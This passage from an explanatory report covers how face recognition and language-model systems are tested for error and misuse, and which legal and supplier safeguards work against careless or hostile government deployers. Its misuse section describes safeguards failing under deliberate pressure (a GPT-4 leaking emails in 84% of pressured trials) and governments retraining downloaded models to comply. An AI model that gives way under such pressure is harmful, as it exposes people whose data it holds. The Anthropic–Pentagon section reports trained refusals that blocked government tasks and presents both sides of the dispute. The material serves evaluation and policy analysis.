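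The results also depend on whose pictures the police search for. At a threshold of 0.70, if police searched for equal numbers of men and women from each ethnic group, 37% of the wrong faces at the top of the list would belong to Black women. The National Physical Laboratory calculated that if the searches matched the make-up of people arrested, that share would be 9%, and white men would be the largest group at 29%. The share would be lower because police would run fewer searches for Black women, but each of those searches would be just as likely to go wrong, so the software would be no fairer.

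Two careful tests of the same live face recognition product produced very different detection rates. Essex Police uses the product, made by Corsight, to compare passers-by with a watchlist. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the software detected 89% of the volunteers on an 18,000-image watchlist and gave a false alert for about one in 5,700 people who were not on it. University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past the police's cameras in Chelmsford. According to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, the system identified only about half of those on the watchlist, though false alerts were again extremely rare.

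The laboratory had used recordings from sunny days in London in 2022. Even within those recordings, detection ranged from 84% in Oxford Street to 93% at Piccadilly Circus, a slightly wider range than the one between demographic groups. A buyer who reads "89%" should therefore ask where and in what weather the test took place, and which product was tested. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* found that an accuracy figure cited for the Essex system came from a test of another company's algorithm.

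In both studies, the software detected Black men best. The Cambridge researchers found that it was significantly more likely to identify Black participants than others. In the laboratory's test, it detected 94% of Black men and 86% of white men, but that difference could have been due to chance. Whether this harms anyone depends on who is on the list. Better detection helps a missing teenager, but if police are looking for suspects, they will catch a larger share of the Black suspects than of equally guilty white ones.

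The laboratory also found no significant difference in false alerts between groups at a threshold of 55, the setting it used for its main results. That is weak evidence of equal treatment, because only three volunteers had a false alert, even against a watchlist of 180,000 images. The laboratory calculated the rate of one in 5,700 by scaling down from that larger list. At a threshold of 50, there were enough false alerts to compare, and the groups differed significantly.

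Essex Police paused its deployments after the Cambridge study. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that the force took advice from the police's chief scientific adviser and others, then settled on a threshold of 55. The adviser thought lowering it to 51 would find slightly more wanted people but was not necessarily worth the extra false alarms. In this case, a test changed how a force uses a system. But the software's good record on false alerts does not show how officers behave when one occurs.

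### Testing people and software together

The National Physical Laboratory excluded officers' checks from all three of its tests. Grother argues that in a police investigation the system is "algorithm + human", and that the false alarm rate depends on both. When the culprit is not in the gallery and the software still returns eight faces, only the person looking at them can prevent a mistake.

People are not very good at picking the right face from a list of candidates. In a 2015 experiment that Grother cites, David White and colleagues showed people a passport photograph beside eight candidates that face recognition software had picked from a large passport database. Students made errors more than half the time with adult faces. Passport officers who used the software at work did no better, though specially trained facial examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate. So even if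 software put the right person on the list 99% of the time, an ordinary passport officer might reach the right answer only about half the time.

Experience alone evidently did not help the passport officers, but selecting reviewers for their ability might help more. Grother also cites a 2018 study by Jonathon Phillips and colleagues, in which professional examiners and "super-recognisers", people with an unusual natural talent for faces, did about equally well on average. Individuals within each group varied a great deal, and some made no errors, so a police force could test each reviewer instead of relying on job titles. Grother thinks people may still beat software at ruling someone out by a small feature that appears in only one of the pictures, and Robert Dillon's scar might have been such a feature.

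The software's result can also influence reviewers. In 2020 John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to judge how similar pairs of faces were. Some first saw a label saying that the faces had already been judged to be the same person or different people. The labels shifted their judgements by a full step on the response scale, whether they believed the earlier decision came from a computer or a human. The labels changed how much similarity the volunteers required before calling two faces a match, but did not make them worse at telling faces apart. This is direct evidence for part of what may have happened in the wrongful arrest cases, although the volunteers were not detectives and no one's freedom was at stake.

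In 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published the results of a larger experiment on discrimination. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made simulated hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system that either discriminated by gender or was designed to be fair. They were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair system led to less biased choices, but participants' own prejudices still affected their decisions. In interviews, professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

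These were simulated decisions in banking and recruitment, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a police station or a benefits office. The result is still worrying for any agency that relies on human reviewers to catch bias. A reviewer who sees one application at a time may be unable to notice that the system treats women worse, because the pattern appears only across hundreds of cases.

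Some evidence also comes from real police work. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the Metropolitan Police's early trials of live face recognition in 2018 and 2019. The software produced 42 alerts that they could assess. Officers dismissed 16 and judged 26 credible. They lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, but 14 were the wrong person. The officers' checks removed some errors, but most of the stops were still mistaken. The software has improved a great deal since then, and 42 alerts are too few to give a precise error rate.

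The total number of flags that reviewers reject doesn't show a benefits office what human review adds. If reviewers look at 1,000 flags, of which 950 are correct, and reject 60, they may have rejected 50 correct flags and only ten incorrect ones. In that case, they caught ten of the 50 errors and introduced 50 new ones.

A good trial would compare the software alone, the reviewers alone and the two together on the same cases, including some that the evaluator knows the software gets wrong. It would use the reviewers' normal workload and time limits, because how well they work during a careful hour in a laboratory is weak evidence of how well they work after hundreds of files at the end of the week. It should also follow each case to the end, because a reviewer may correctly mark a match as doubtful and a colleague may then leave that doubt out of a warrant application.

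### Testing for misuse

Tests of deliberate misuse mostly concern language models and other general-purpose AI, because people can use them for purposes the developer never intended. Developers and outside evaluators test whether a model can do a harmful task, whether it refuses, and whether it still refuses when someone tries to get around the refusal.

A capability test measures how well a model does a harmful task with its safeguards switched off. To test for surveillance, an evaluator could invent a few thousand social media posts, ask the model to find the authors who plan to attend a demonstration, and compare its list with the correct one. Speed and cost also matter. An analyst who reads 200 posts an hour would need 5,000 hours to read a million, so even a less accurate model could make mass monitoring affordable for the first time.

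But market researchers and charities also want the ability to sort posts by opinion, so developers cannot simply remove it. Hoffmann found that harm so far has been only weakly related to a model's capability, and that many incidents involve simple, single-purpose systems. For example, no test of advanced AI would detect the rules on the Xinjiang platform that flag people for using too much electricity.

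A refusal test gives the model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones that resemble them, and counts the mistakes on both. Evaluators need both counts because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the harmful set. The base rate of misuse also matters. Suppose a million people ask a model to summarise political posts, and 100 of them work for a security service hunting critics. A model that refuses 90% of the abusive requests and 2% of the others will turn away 90 abusers and about 20,000 journalists, students and campaigners, and the ten abusers it still helps may be enough for the security service.

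Tests under pressure measure whether safeguards survive deliberate attempts to defeat them. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) illustrates this with published results on whether a 2023 version of GPT-4 would reveal somebody's email address that it should have kept private. It did so in 0% of trials without pressure, 51% under light pressure and 84% under stronger pressure. The average of 45% would hide the most useful finding, that the safeguard worked reliably only when nobody tried to defeat it. Galdon Clavell and colleagues therefore grade a system on its worst result. The model is long out of date and the figures don't describe current models, but the reasoning still applies.

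If a safeguard fails in only 5% of independent attempts, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. An evaluation should therefore report how much time and skill an attacker needed, as well as how often the safeguard held. Neither the safeguard nor the evaluation protects against a government that downloads a model and retrains it to comply, because that government controls the safeguards.

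### How much is known about requests from repressive states

There is little published evidence on whether language models help with surveillance, censorship or the targeting of critics. *SocialHarmBench*, which Punya Syon Pandey and colleagues released in 2025, is one of the few tests designed for such requests. Its 585 prompts cover 34 countries and seven categories, including surveillance, propaganda and political manipulation. Some downloadable models complied with nearly every prompt in some categories. Mistral-7B, for example, gave harmful answers to as many as 97% or 98% of prompts about propaganda, political manipulation and the rewriting of history.

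Mistral-7B is a small model from 2023, so its results are a poor guide to how today's best models would behave. They are more relevant to models a security ministry could already run on its own computers. The test also measures only whether a model will produce a harmful text, not whether the text would be useful to a police force.

The prompts in such a test need to be recognisably harmful, or nobody could decide what the right response is. Real requests are often much duller, like the paperwork in the cases OpenAI reported. A standard refusal test could include a request to plan a smear campaign, and count a refusal as a success, but never include a request to edit progress reports on one. A more realistic test would give the model a project over several weeks, as an official would, and have specialists judge how much the finished work would help a repressive agency. Such tests would cost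 far more than a list of prompts, and the specialists would sometimes disagree.

### Separate disciplines or one assessment

Many engineers treat accidents and attacks as different problems that need different experts. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, defend this view with an example from computer networks. Alice sends Bob a message and wants him to know if it changes on the way. To detect changes caused by random noise, she can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. Bob repeats the calculation, and if the results don't match, he knows something went wrong. But an attacker who alters the message can also replace the checksum with a new one that matches. To detect that, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key only she and Bob have.

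A random sample of ordinary cases is the right way to estimate how often an AI benefits system will make mistakes, because claimants' circumstances do not change in order to fool it. It is a bad way to test a safeguard against misuse, because an attacker will look for the one request in a thousand that works. Checking that a system works properly in normal use (quality assurance) therefore requires representative data, while working out who might abuse it and how (threat modelling) requires people who think like attackers. It would be a mistake to give both jobs to a team that knows only one of them.

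Testing for accidents and testing for misuse still overlap. Lin and colleagues point out that an attack can cause an accident, such as a crash after somebody hacks a self-driving car, and that an ordinary flaw can help an attacker get in. In government, for example, careless decisions about what to store in the Afghan payroll records gave others the opportunity to abuse the data.

A bigger problem is that neither safety nor security specialists have to ask whether a system should exist. Lin and colleagues define safety as avoiding unintended harm and security as withstanding attacks on the system. A platform that accurately finds members of a minority and that no hacker can break into could do well on both, because the harm to its victims is intended and the victims are not attacking it. Excellent work by both kinds of specialist could leave the police better equipped to detain people.

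Galdon Clavell and colleagues prefer a single audit scheme. Theirs covers 70 kinds of risk in ten categories, which include bias, reliability, security and misuse, and the readiness of the organisation that will use the system. It makes gaps visible, because an untested risk appears as an empty entry. They work for Eticas, an auditing company, and have kept most of their scoring rules private, so outsiders cannot easily check how the scheme would grade a particular system. Their worked example concerns leaked email addresses, which are much easier to count than political persecution.

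It is probably best to run one assessment that includes separate tests. It should begin with what the deployer wants to do, who will use the system and what happens to the people it flags, because the answers determine whether better accuracy is desirable. An evaluator can then send questions about error rates to statisticians and questions about abuse to people who know how to attack a system. If the assessment starts with the software, everyone may do their part well and assume that somebody else has approved the purpose. Some laws require agencies to assess a system's impact before using it, but these assessments still depend on what the agency tells the assessor.

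No test of a model can reveal the deployer's aim. A request to list everyone who plans to attend a march on Saturday could come from the organisers, from police planning road closures or from police planning arrests, and the correct list would be the same in each case. Testing the operators helps only a little, because people who know they are being evaluated can behave well until the evaluation ends.

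Evidence of the deployer's aim has to come from outside the model, for example from who is on a watchlist and why. Essex Police uses crime data and intelligence to list people who are wanted, missing or at risk, so it does not routinely collect demographic data about them. The laboratory's test could not check those selections because it used its own volunteers and a stock of custody photographs. If a force filled its watchlist with the organisers of lawful protests, the software could still find 89% of them and give a false alert for one passer-by in 5,700.

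## Which safeguards work against each kind of harm

A test can measure how well police find the people on a watchlist, but someone has to check separately why those people are on it and what happens to them afterwards. Every safeguard therefore relies on a person or institution to apply it. A careless deployer will often follow a clear rule if that is easy, but a hostile one will follow it only if somebody outside its control can force it to.

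### Corroboration rules

A corroboration rule forbids police to act on a face match until they have other evidence. Detroit agreed to the best-known one in June 2024, when it settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams for $300,000. Williams had spent about 30 hours in a Detroit jail in January 2020 after a face search wrongly linked him to a theft of watches.

Detroit police may no longer arrest anyone solely because of a face search, or because of a line-up that directly follows one, according to the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy*. They also may not hold a line-up without independent, reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime. The second rule would have protected Robert Dillon in Florida, because the number plate search and the phone call gave police no such evidence, and they could not have shown his photograph to the restaurant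 manager. The Florida detective applied for his warrant in July 2024, the month after Detroit settled.

Other terms are meant to keep doubts from being lost as a case passes from one person to the next. Examiners must tell detectives, courts and lawyers about anything that made a search less reliable, according to ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*. The city also had to audit every case since 2017 in which police used face recognition to get an arrest warrant. Police must inform the prosecutor if the only evidence was a face search, or a face search and a line-up, according to an ACLU summary (2024). A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years, during which Detroit may not weaken these protections.

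Outside enforcement probably matters as much as a policy's wording. The Washington Post examined 23 US police departments with detailed records and reported in January 2025 that 15 had arrested people after a face match without independent evidence. Most of those arrests broke the departments' own policies. Detroit's police chief had already announced in August 2023 that officers needed other evidence of a suspect's "means, ability and opportunity", according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. The settlement made a similar requirement enforceable, but only until mid-2028.

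Requiring corroboration does little to protect someone who did what the state wants to punish. Moscow police had plenty of other evidence against Nikolay Glukhin, so they could easily have met Detroit's standard and still arrested him for a peaceful protest.

### Human review with the power to overrule

A reviewer needs the underlying evidence, enough time and real authority to reject a flag before anyone acts on it. Time is the easiest of these to check. If an agency's system produces 1,000 flags a day and each takes ten minutes to review, the agency needs 21 reviewers working eight-hour days. If it employs only two, they have less than a minute for each flag.

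Leaving the final decision to a person can be a weak safeguard if that person fears the consequences of going against the software. Hoffmann describes NarxCare, software that gives US doctors and pharmacists a score for each patient's risk of opioid misuse. The company that sells it says the score should only inform their decisions. But many states require them to consult the program before prescribing controlled drugs, and in some states law enforcement can see the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear losing their licences have relied heavily on the scores, and some patients with a real need have struggled to get their medication.

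An agency that wants reviewers to overrule the software therefore has to protect those who do. Even then, reviewers may miss errors or follow biased advice, as the experiments on human oversight found.

Internal review fails against a hostile deployer because the reviewers work for that deployer. Officers in Xinjiang personally investigated people the platform flagged, and most of those people still ended up in camps. Michael McDonald at the National Endowment for the Humanities asked DOGE to spare some grants, but he had already conceded that the decision was not his.

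### Notice and appeal

An appeal can correct an error that the deployer has missed if the affected person knows about the decision and has a fair chance to contest it. Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would get, and many recipients lost hours even though their health had not changed. Hoffmann reports that the software miscalculated the results for more than 19% of them, partly because it mishandled diabetes and cerebral palsy. People complained, but neither the agency nor the supplier found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

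Appeals correct few errors if each ruling applies only to the person who appealed. Suppose an agency issues 1,000 false debts, 5% of the recipients appeal, and 90% of those win. The appeals cancel 45 debts and leave 955. If the first successful appeal obliged the agency to check every debt that relied on the same rule, the agency could cancel all 1,000. Australia's tribunal rulings against income averaging did not force such a check.

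The agency should also wait for the outcome before it collects. Otherwise a person who wins may still have gone months without the money. Hoffmann recommends that deployers run their own complaint procedures with human review, because many people cannot afford to go to court.

These procedures can restrain a hostile government if an independent judge hears the case, as the humanities grant holders found. People in Xinjiang had no such judge. People also can't appeal against a secret programme if they are never told that it flagged them.

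### Logging

A log automatically records each use of a system, including who ran a search, when, why and with what result. It helps auditors find other errors after the first, though it does not prevent the first one. Detroit's audit of past cases used a log of face recognition requests, according to the *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024). Glukhin had no such record to rely on in Moscow.

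Engineers can make a log difficult to alter undetected by adding to each entry a code calculated from the entry before it. If someone changes or removes an entry, the codes no longer match. But an outside body has to keep a copy of the codes, because an operator with the only copy could recalculate them all.

Logs cannot show a search that an official never recorded or a discussion held elsewhere. The two DOGE staff who cancelled the humanities grants used a messaging app that deleted their messages. Logs also create a privacy risk, since a list of everyone police have searched for would be useful to a blackmailer or a later government.

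### Stopping at an implausible flag rate

An agency can set a limit in advance on how many people a system should flag, and suspend the system if it exceeds that limit. Let q be the share of people flagged and b the largest share who could plausibly warrant a flag. If q is larger than b, at least 1 − b/q of the flags must be false, however good the software is. For example, if a benefits office is confident that it has overpaid no more than 10% of claimants but its system flags 30%, at least two thirds of the flags are wrong.

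The estimate of b has to come from outside the system, such as from a careful check of a few hundred random files. It can be wrong, as it might have been for the English tests in Britain, where cheating really was common. The limit should therefore trigger a pause and a check.

Australia's interventions against benefit recipients rose about fortyfold in a year, which any sensible limit on flags would have caught. But the budget depended on savings from those interventions, so the official with the power to stop them should not have been responsible for the savings. A limit on flags would not have helped Dillon, because a single wrongful arrest does not change the rate much. In Xinjiang, officials had arrest quotas, so a high number of flags gave them no reason to stop.

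### What US and EU law requires of careful deployers

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, or OMB, which oversees US federal agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-25-21. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as a basis for decisions about matters such as civil rights, privacy, housing, employment and safety, as ML Strategies (2025) summarises it. *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, lists seven minimum practices:

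- testing before deployment;
- an assessment of the AI's likely impact;
- continued monitoring for poor performance and harm;
- training for the people who use it;
- human oversight and accountability;
- remedies or appeals;
- consultation with users and the public.

The law firm Winston & Strawn says people harmed by a decision should get a timely human review. OMB requires agencies to have a plan for suspending high-impact AI that performs badly, and to stop using it if they cannot adequately reduce the risk.

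Much of this would have helped in the careless cases, but agencies largely supervise themselves. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, though the agency must publish the waiver and report it to OMB. Agencies also had a year, until April 2026, to document their compliance. In January 2026, Wired reported that ICE had classed its face recognition app, Mobile Fortify, as high-impact but had not finished the impact assessment. The deadline had not passed, but agents were already using the app to scan people in the street. The memorandum also exempts national security systems, which are among the most likely tools of repression.

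The EU's AI Act of 2024, a binding law, classes many systems for policing, migration, the courts and public benefits as high-risk. Providers, who are usually the developers, must manage risks, use suitable data, build in logging and design the system so that people can oversee it. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign competent people with the authority to override the system, keep logs for at least six months and suspend use if they find a serious risk. Public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using such a system. They must generally tell people when it helps to make decisions about them, and those people can ask for an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them.

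Two trained people must separately confirm a face match before a deployer acts on it, although national law can exempt the police where this requirement would be disproportionate. Two listeners also checked each voice match in the English tests, so the rule will help only if the second person judges the match independently of the first.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but amendments passed that year delayed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply. The Act might not have covered Robodebt at all, because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

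### Prohibitions

A ban removes the need to prove what a particular operator intended. Article 5 of the AI Act has applied since February 2025. Among other things, it forbids:

- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality;
- building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras;
- using biometric data to infer a person's race, religion or political opinions, with some exceptions;
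- scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment.

Article 5 also bans police from using live face recognition in public places, unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to look for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

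A member state must first pass a law allowing such searches, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours and delete the results if it is refused.

Fining people for attending Pride under Hungary's 2025 law on banned marches fits none of the three purposes, so police could not lawfully scan the crowd live to do it. Article 5 covers only live use and short delays, so it would not stop them from searching recorded footage the following week. Another part of the Act will forbid untargeted searches of recordings when the search has no link to a crime or a comparable threat, which would probably include searches made to fine marchers. But that rule is one of the high-risk duties, which do not apply until December 2027.

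Bans work well against careless agencies, which can no longer buy the prohibited system. Companies that break Article 5 of the EU AI Act face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each member state decides whether its own public authorities can be fined. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for defence or national security, so a government that wants to monitor its critics has a reason to call them a security threat.

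### Warrants

A warrant requirement means an official must persuade a judge before searching or arresting someone. It offers little protection against carelessness if the judge sees only the evidence that supports the application, as apparently happened in Dillon's case. Requiring detectives to attach the original picture, the full list of candidates and any contrary evidence would help.

More importantly, warrants slow mass surveillance down. The Xinjiang platform picked out 40,557 users of one file-sharing app. A judge who spent half an hour on each user's warrant application would need about 20,000 hours, or ten years of full-time work, to review them all.

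A warrant requirement works only if the judge is independent and officials can't easily avoid it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past locations from a phone company. Federal agencies have since bought similar data from commercial brokers without a warrant.

### Limits on data collection

Deleting records prevents anyone from misusing them later. New Hampshire requires police to delete number plate scans within three minutes unless they match a wanted vehicle. If cameras read a million plates a day, police would hold about 2,000 non-matching scans at any moment under this rule, compared with 365 million if they kept scans for a year.

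Deleting data protects people even if the next government won't cooperate, which is why it would have been so valuable in Afghanistan. A hostile government can start collecting its own data, but it cannot recover what was deleted from earlier years. Governments cannot avoid holding some data, such as the addresses on tax returns, and the best protection for that data is a strict limit on who else may have it.

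Less data can occasionally make careless decisions worse. Robodebt's designers needed more detail about people's fortnightly earnings, and they went ahead without it.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

A supplier can refuse to provide technology or withdraw it later. In August 2025 the Guardian, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Israel's military surveillance agency, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service. Sources in the unit said officers had used the recordings to prepare air strikes and to find grounds for arresting people in the West Bank. The Israeli military says it acts under international law to counter terrorism.

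Microsoft investigated, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said the company does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Its review had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's report, including the use of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft relied on its own business records and did not read the customer's data.

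A review that Microsoft published in May had found no evidence that the military was breaking its terms. The company needed journalists with sources inside the unit to tell it what to look for. According to the Guardian, the unit moved the data soon after the August article, reportedly intending to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, including for cybersecurity. The refusal made the surveillance less convenient and perhaps more expensive, but there is no public evidence that it stopped the surveillance.

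### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set its limits in advance. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

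On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to accept. When it refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" and told military contractors to stop doing any business with it. He formalised the designation under two laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

The government's case begins with who should run the armed forces. It had asked only for lawful uses, and elected officials, commanders and judges already decide what the law allows. Voters cannot remove a technology executive who decides differently. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations, and his department gave several reasons for thinking that this was a practical danger:

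- In a meeting in December 2025, according to the Pentagon official Emil Michael, Anthropic said the military would have to call it in real time to get an exception to a restriction.
- An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while speaking to a contractor.
- Michael wrote that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the Pentagon would be depending on a "black box controlled by a hostile party".
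- Anthropic had criticised the department in the press while the two sides were still negotiating.

Thayer (2026), writing from a think tank close to the administration, supports the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argues that a supplier creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of technology that a mission depends on. Even if the supplier has no wish to sabotage the mission, a commander who learns halfway through an operation that the software will not do a task has a serious problem.

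On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

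Lin also thought officials had not acted as if they feared sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would treat Anthropic as essential to national security. The day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here." Amodei had also told the Pentagon that he had no objection to the operation his executive had asked about. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but held that it had gone much further.

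The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled the other way on 25 September by two votes to one, holding in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had ample support for excluding Claude. The majority pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into the model, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The dispute over the military operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. In the majority's view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions about regulating AI.

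The courts disagreed partly because they were applying different laws. The law before Lin concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", while the law before the appeals court covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority read "manipulate" as requiring no bad motive, so it looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that opposes the ruling. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for people who subvert systems by deception. But the difference in wording does not explain why the courts also reached opposite conclusions about free speech.

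They also relied on different facts about Claude. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two disputed contract terms. The appeals court considered the model's training, which can make it refuse a request even if nobody at the company is monitoring it. These two points can both be true. One refusal in the record occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Lin found that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix it.

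On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not ruled on the request by late November.

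Nobody has shown that the Pentagon planned to put Americans under mass surveillance, so Anthropic was refusing to accept a risk, and the government has a fair point that it is strange for a private company to judge that risk. The refusal also had limited effect. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and its rival OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break. If the appeals ruling stands, the next supplier will know that it can lose more than the contract by keeping such a restriction.

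### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Who has to act | Careless deployer | Hostile deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corroboration rule | Detectives and courts | Strong, if evidence must come before a line-up | Weak, because the state can often prove that someone protested |
| Human review | The deployer's staff | Useful, if they have time and authority | Fails, because they work for the deployer |
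| Notice and appeal | The affected person and a tribunal | Useful, if one win corrects similar cases | Works only before independent judges |
| Logging | The deployer and an auditor | Helps to find and trace errors | Weak, unless an outsider holds a copy |
| Limit on flags | An official who can stop the system | Strong against mass errors, but not single ones | Fails, because more flags may be the aim |
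| Prohibition | Regulators and courts | Strong | Works only if they can act against the state |
| Warrant | A judge | Depends on an honest, complete application | Strong against mass searches, if judges are independent |
| Data limits | Lawmakers and system designers | Reduces leaks, but may leave too little evidence | Protects against a later government more than the current one |
| Supplier refusal | The supplier | Can stop an unsuitable use | Causes delay until the buyer finds another supplier |

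### Choosing measures by intent

Some researchers assign safeguards according to whether anyone intends harm. Chin (2025) does this in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, using intent as one of seven dimensions.

| Intentional risk | Unintentional risk |
|---|---|
| "Know your customer" checks on buyers | Better accountability mechanisms |
| Detecting and disrupting malicious use | Analysis of what caused AI incidents |
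| Stronger security for models | |
| Stronger cybersecurity | |
| Documented arguments that safeguards against misuse work | |
| Governing AI as a technology with civilian and military uses | |

The measures for intentional risk rely on the developer wanting to stop the user, as OpenAI did when it closed accounts used to help plan surveillance. That was not the case in Xinjiang, where a state-owned company built the platform for the police, and stronger cybersecurity would mostly have protected the police from outsiders. Identity checks would also have been of little use to Microsoft, which already knew its customer was the Israeli military but lacked information about what the customer was storing.

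Analysing incidents would have helped the careless agencies, especially in Michigan and Australia, where the same fault produced thousands of false accusations or debts. Accountability can help against both careless and deliberate harm. The harm DOGE did was deliberate, yet a lawsuit exposed how it had chosen which humanities grants to cancel and led a judge to void the cancellations.

Chin is writing about catastrophes such as biological attacks, where a developer and a malicious customer are the right people to consider. He lists some measures that would suit careless agencies, such as impact assessments for harm to outsiders, under other dimensions. The table is a reasonable starting point for an AI company, but it leaves out government customers.

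### When the state writes the rules

The main objection to separate regimes is that a repressive state can write, waive or ignore the rules meant to restrain it. Russia left the European Convention on Human Rights, and Hungary passed a law allowing the facial recognition searches it wanted. On this view, independent courts, good records and limits on data can already stop both a careless agency and a hostile one, so a special regime for repression would add nothing, whether or not a country has strong courts.

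This is largely right about courts. The grant holders won under ordinary free speech and equal protection law, without a statute about AI. Under a general rule, victims also don't have to prove a motive, which can take years. The judge who halted the transfer of taxpayers' addresses to ICE could do so because the tax agency had broken the disclosure rules, without deciding whether anyone meant to repress immigrants.

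The lawmakers who write a rule are often not the officials it later restrains. Congress wrote the National Endowment for the Humanities' mandate decades before DOGE existed, and Hungary's police are subject to an EU law that Hungary's parliament cannot repeal. Rules made in advance can therefore hold for a while after a government turns hostile, especially if someone outside that government enforces them.

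The objection also applies less well to safeguards that depend on a system's purpose. Courts could enforce a corroboration rule perfectly and still find Glukhin guilty of an unauthorised protest. To protect him, they would need a rule against using face recognition on peaceful protesters, however accurate the match.

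## What export rules can and cannot prevent

A ban on using face recognition against peaceful protesters does little in a country where nobody can enforce it against the police. But if the police buy their cameras and software abroad, officials in the seller's country can block the sale without help from the buyer's courts.

### One sale under three kinds of control

Most export controls require a company to get a licence before it ships a product or gives a foreign customer access to it. A government can require the licence because of what the product is, who is buying it, or what the buyer will do with it (an end-use control).

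Suppose a European company agrees to sell a face recognition system to the interior ministry of a country that jails people for protesting. The order covers 2,000 street cameras, servers with advanced chips, matching software and a team of engineers to install it all.

Under a product control, officials compare each item with a published list. European and American lists draw on the Wassenaar Arrangement, a non-binding agreement among 42 governments to coordinate controls on weapons and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The chips may be on a list, but ordinary cameras and face-matching software generally are not, so the company could ship those without asking permission. Amnesty International reported in 2020 that Morpho, a French company now part of Idemia, had won a contract in 2015 to supply face recognition equipment to the Shanghai police.

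A buyer control depends on a list of names. If the ministry is on it, the company may need a licence even for ordinary office computers. But somebody must already have put the ministry on the list, and the ministry can try to order through a distributor that isn't on it.

An end-use control needs no list of products or buyers. If the ministry's tender is for software to identify people at unauthorised demonstrations, the control applies even if the product is new and the buyer has never bought anything before. If the tender only mentions "public safety", the company and the licensing officials have to work out the purpose from the ministry's past behaviour. End-use controls therefore cover the widest range of sales, but they are also the easiest to avoid by not asking how the product will be used.

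### The EU's control on repressive use

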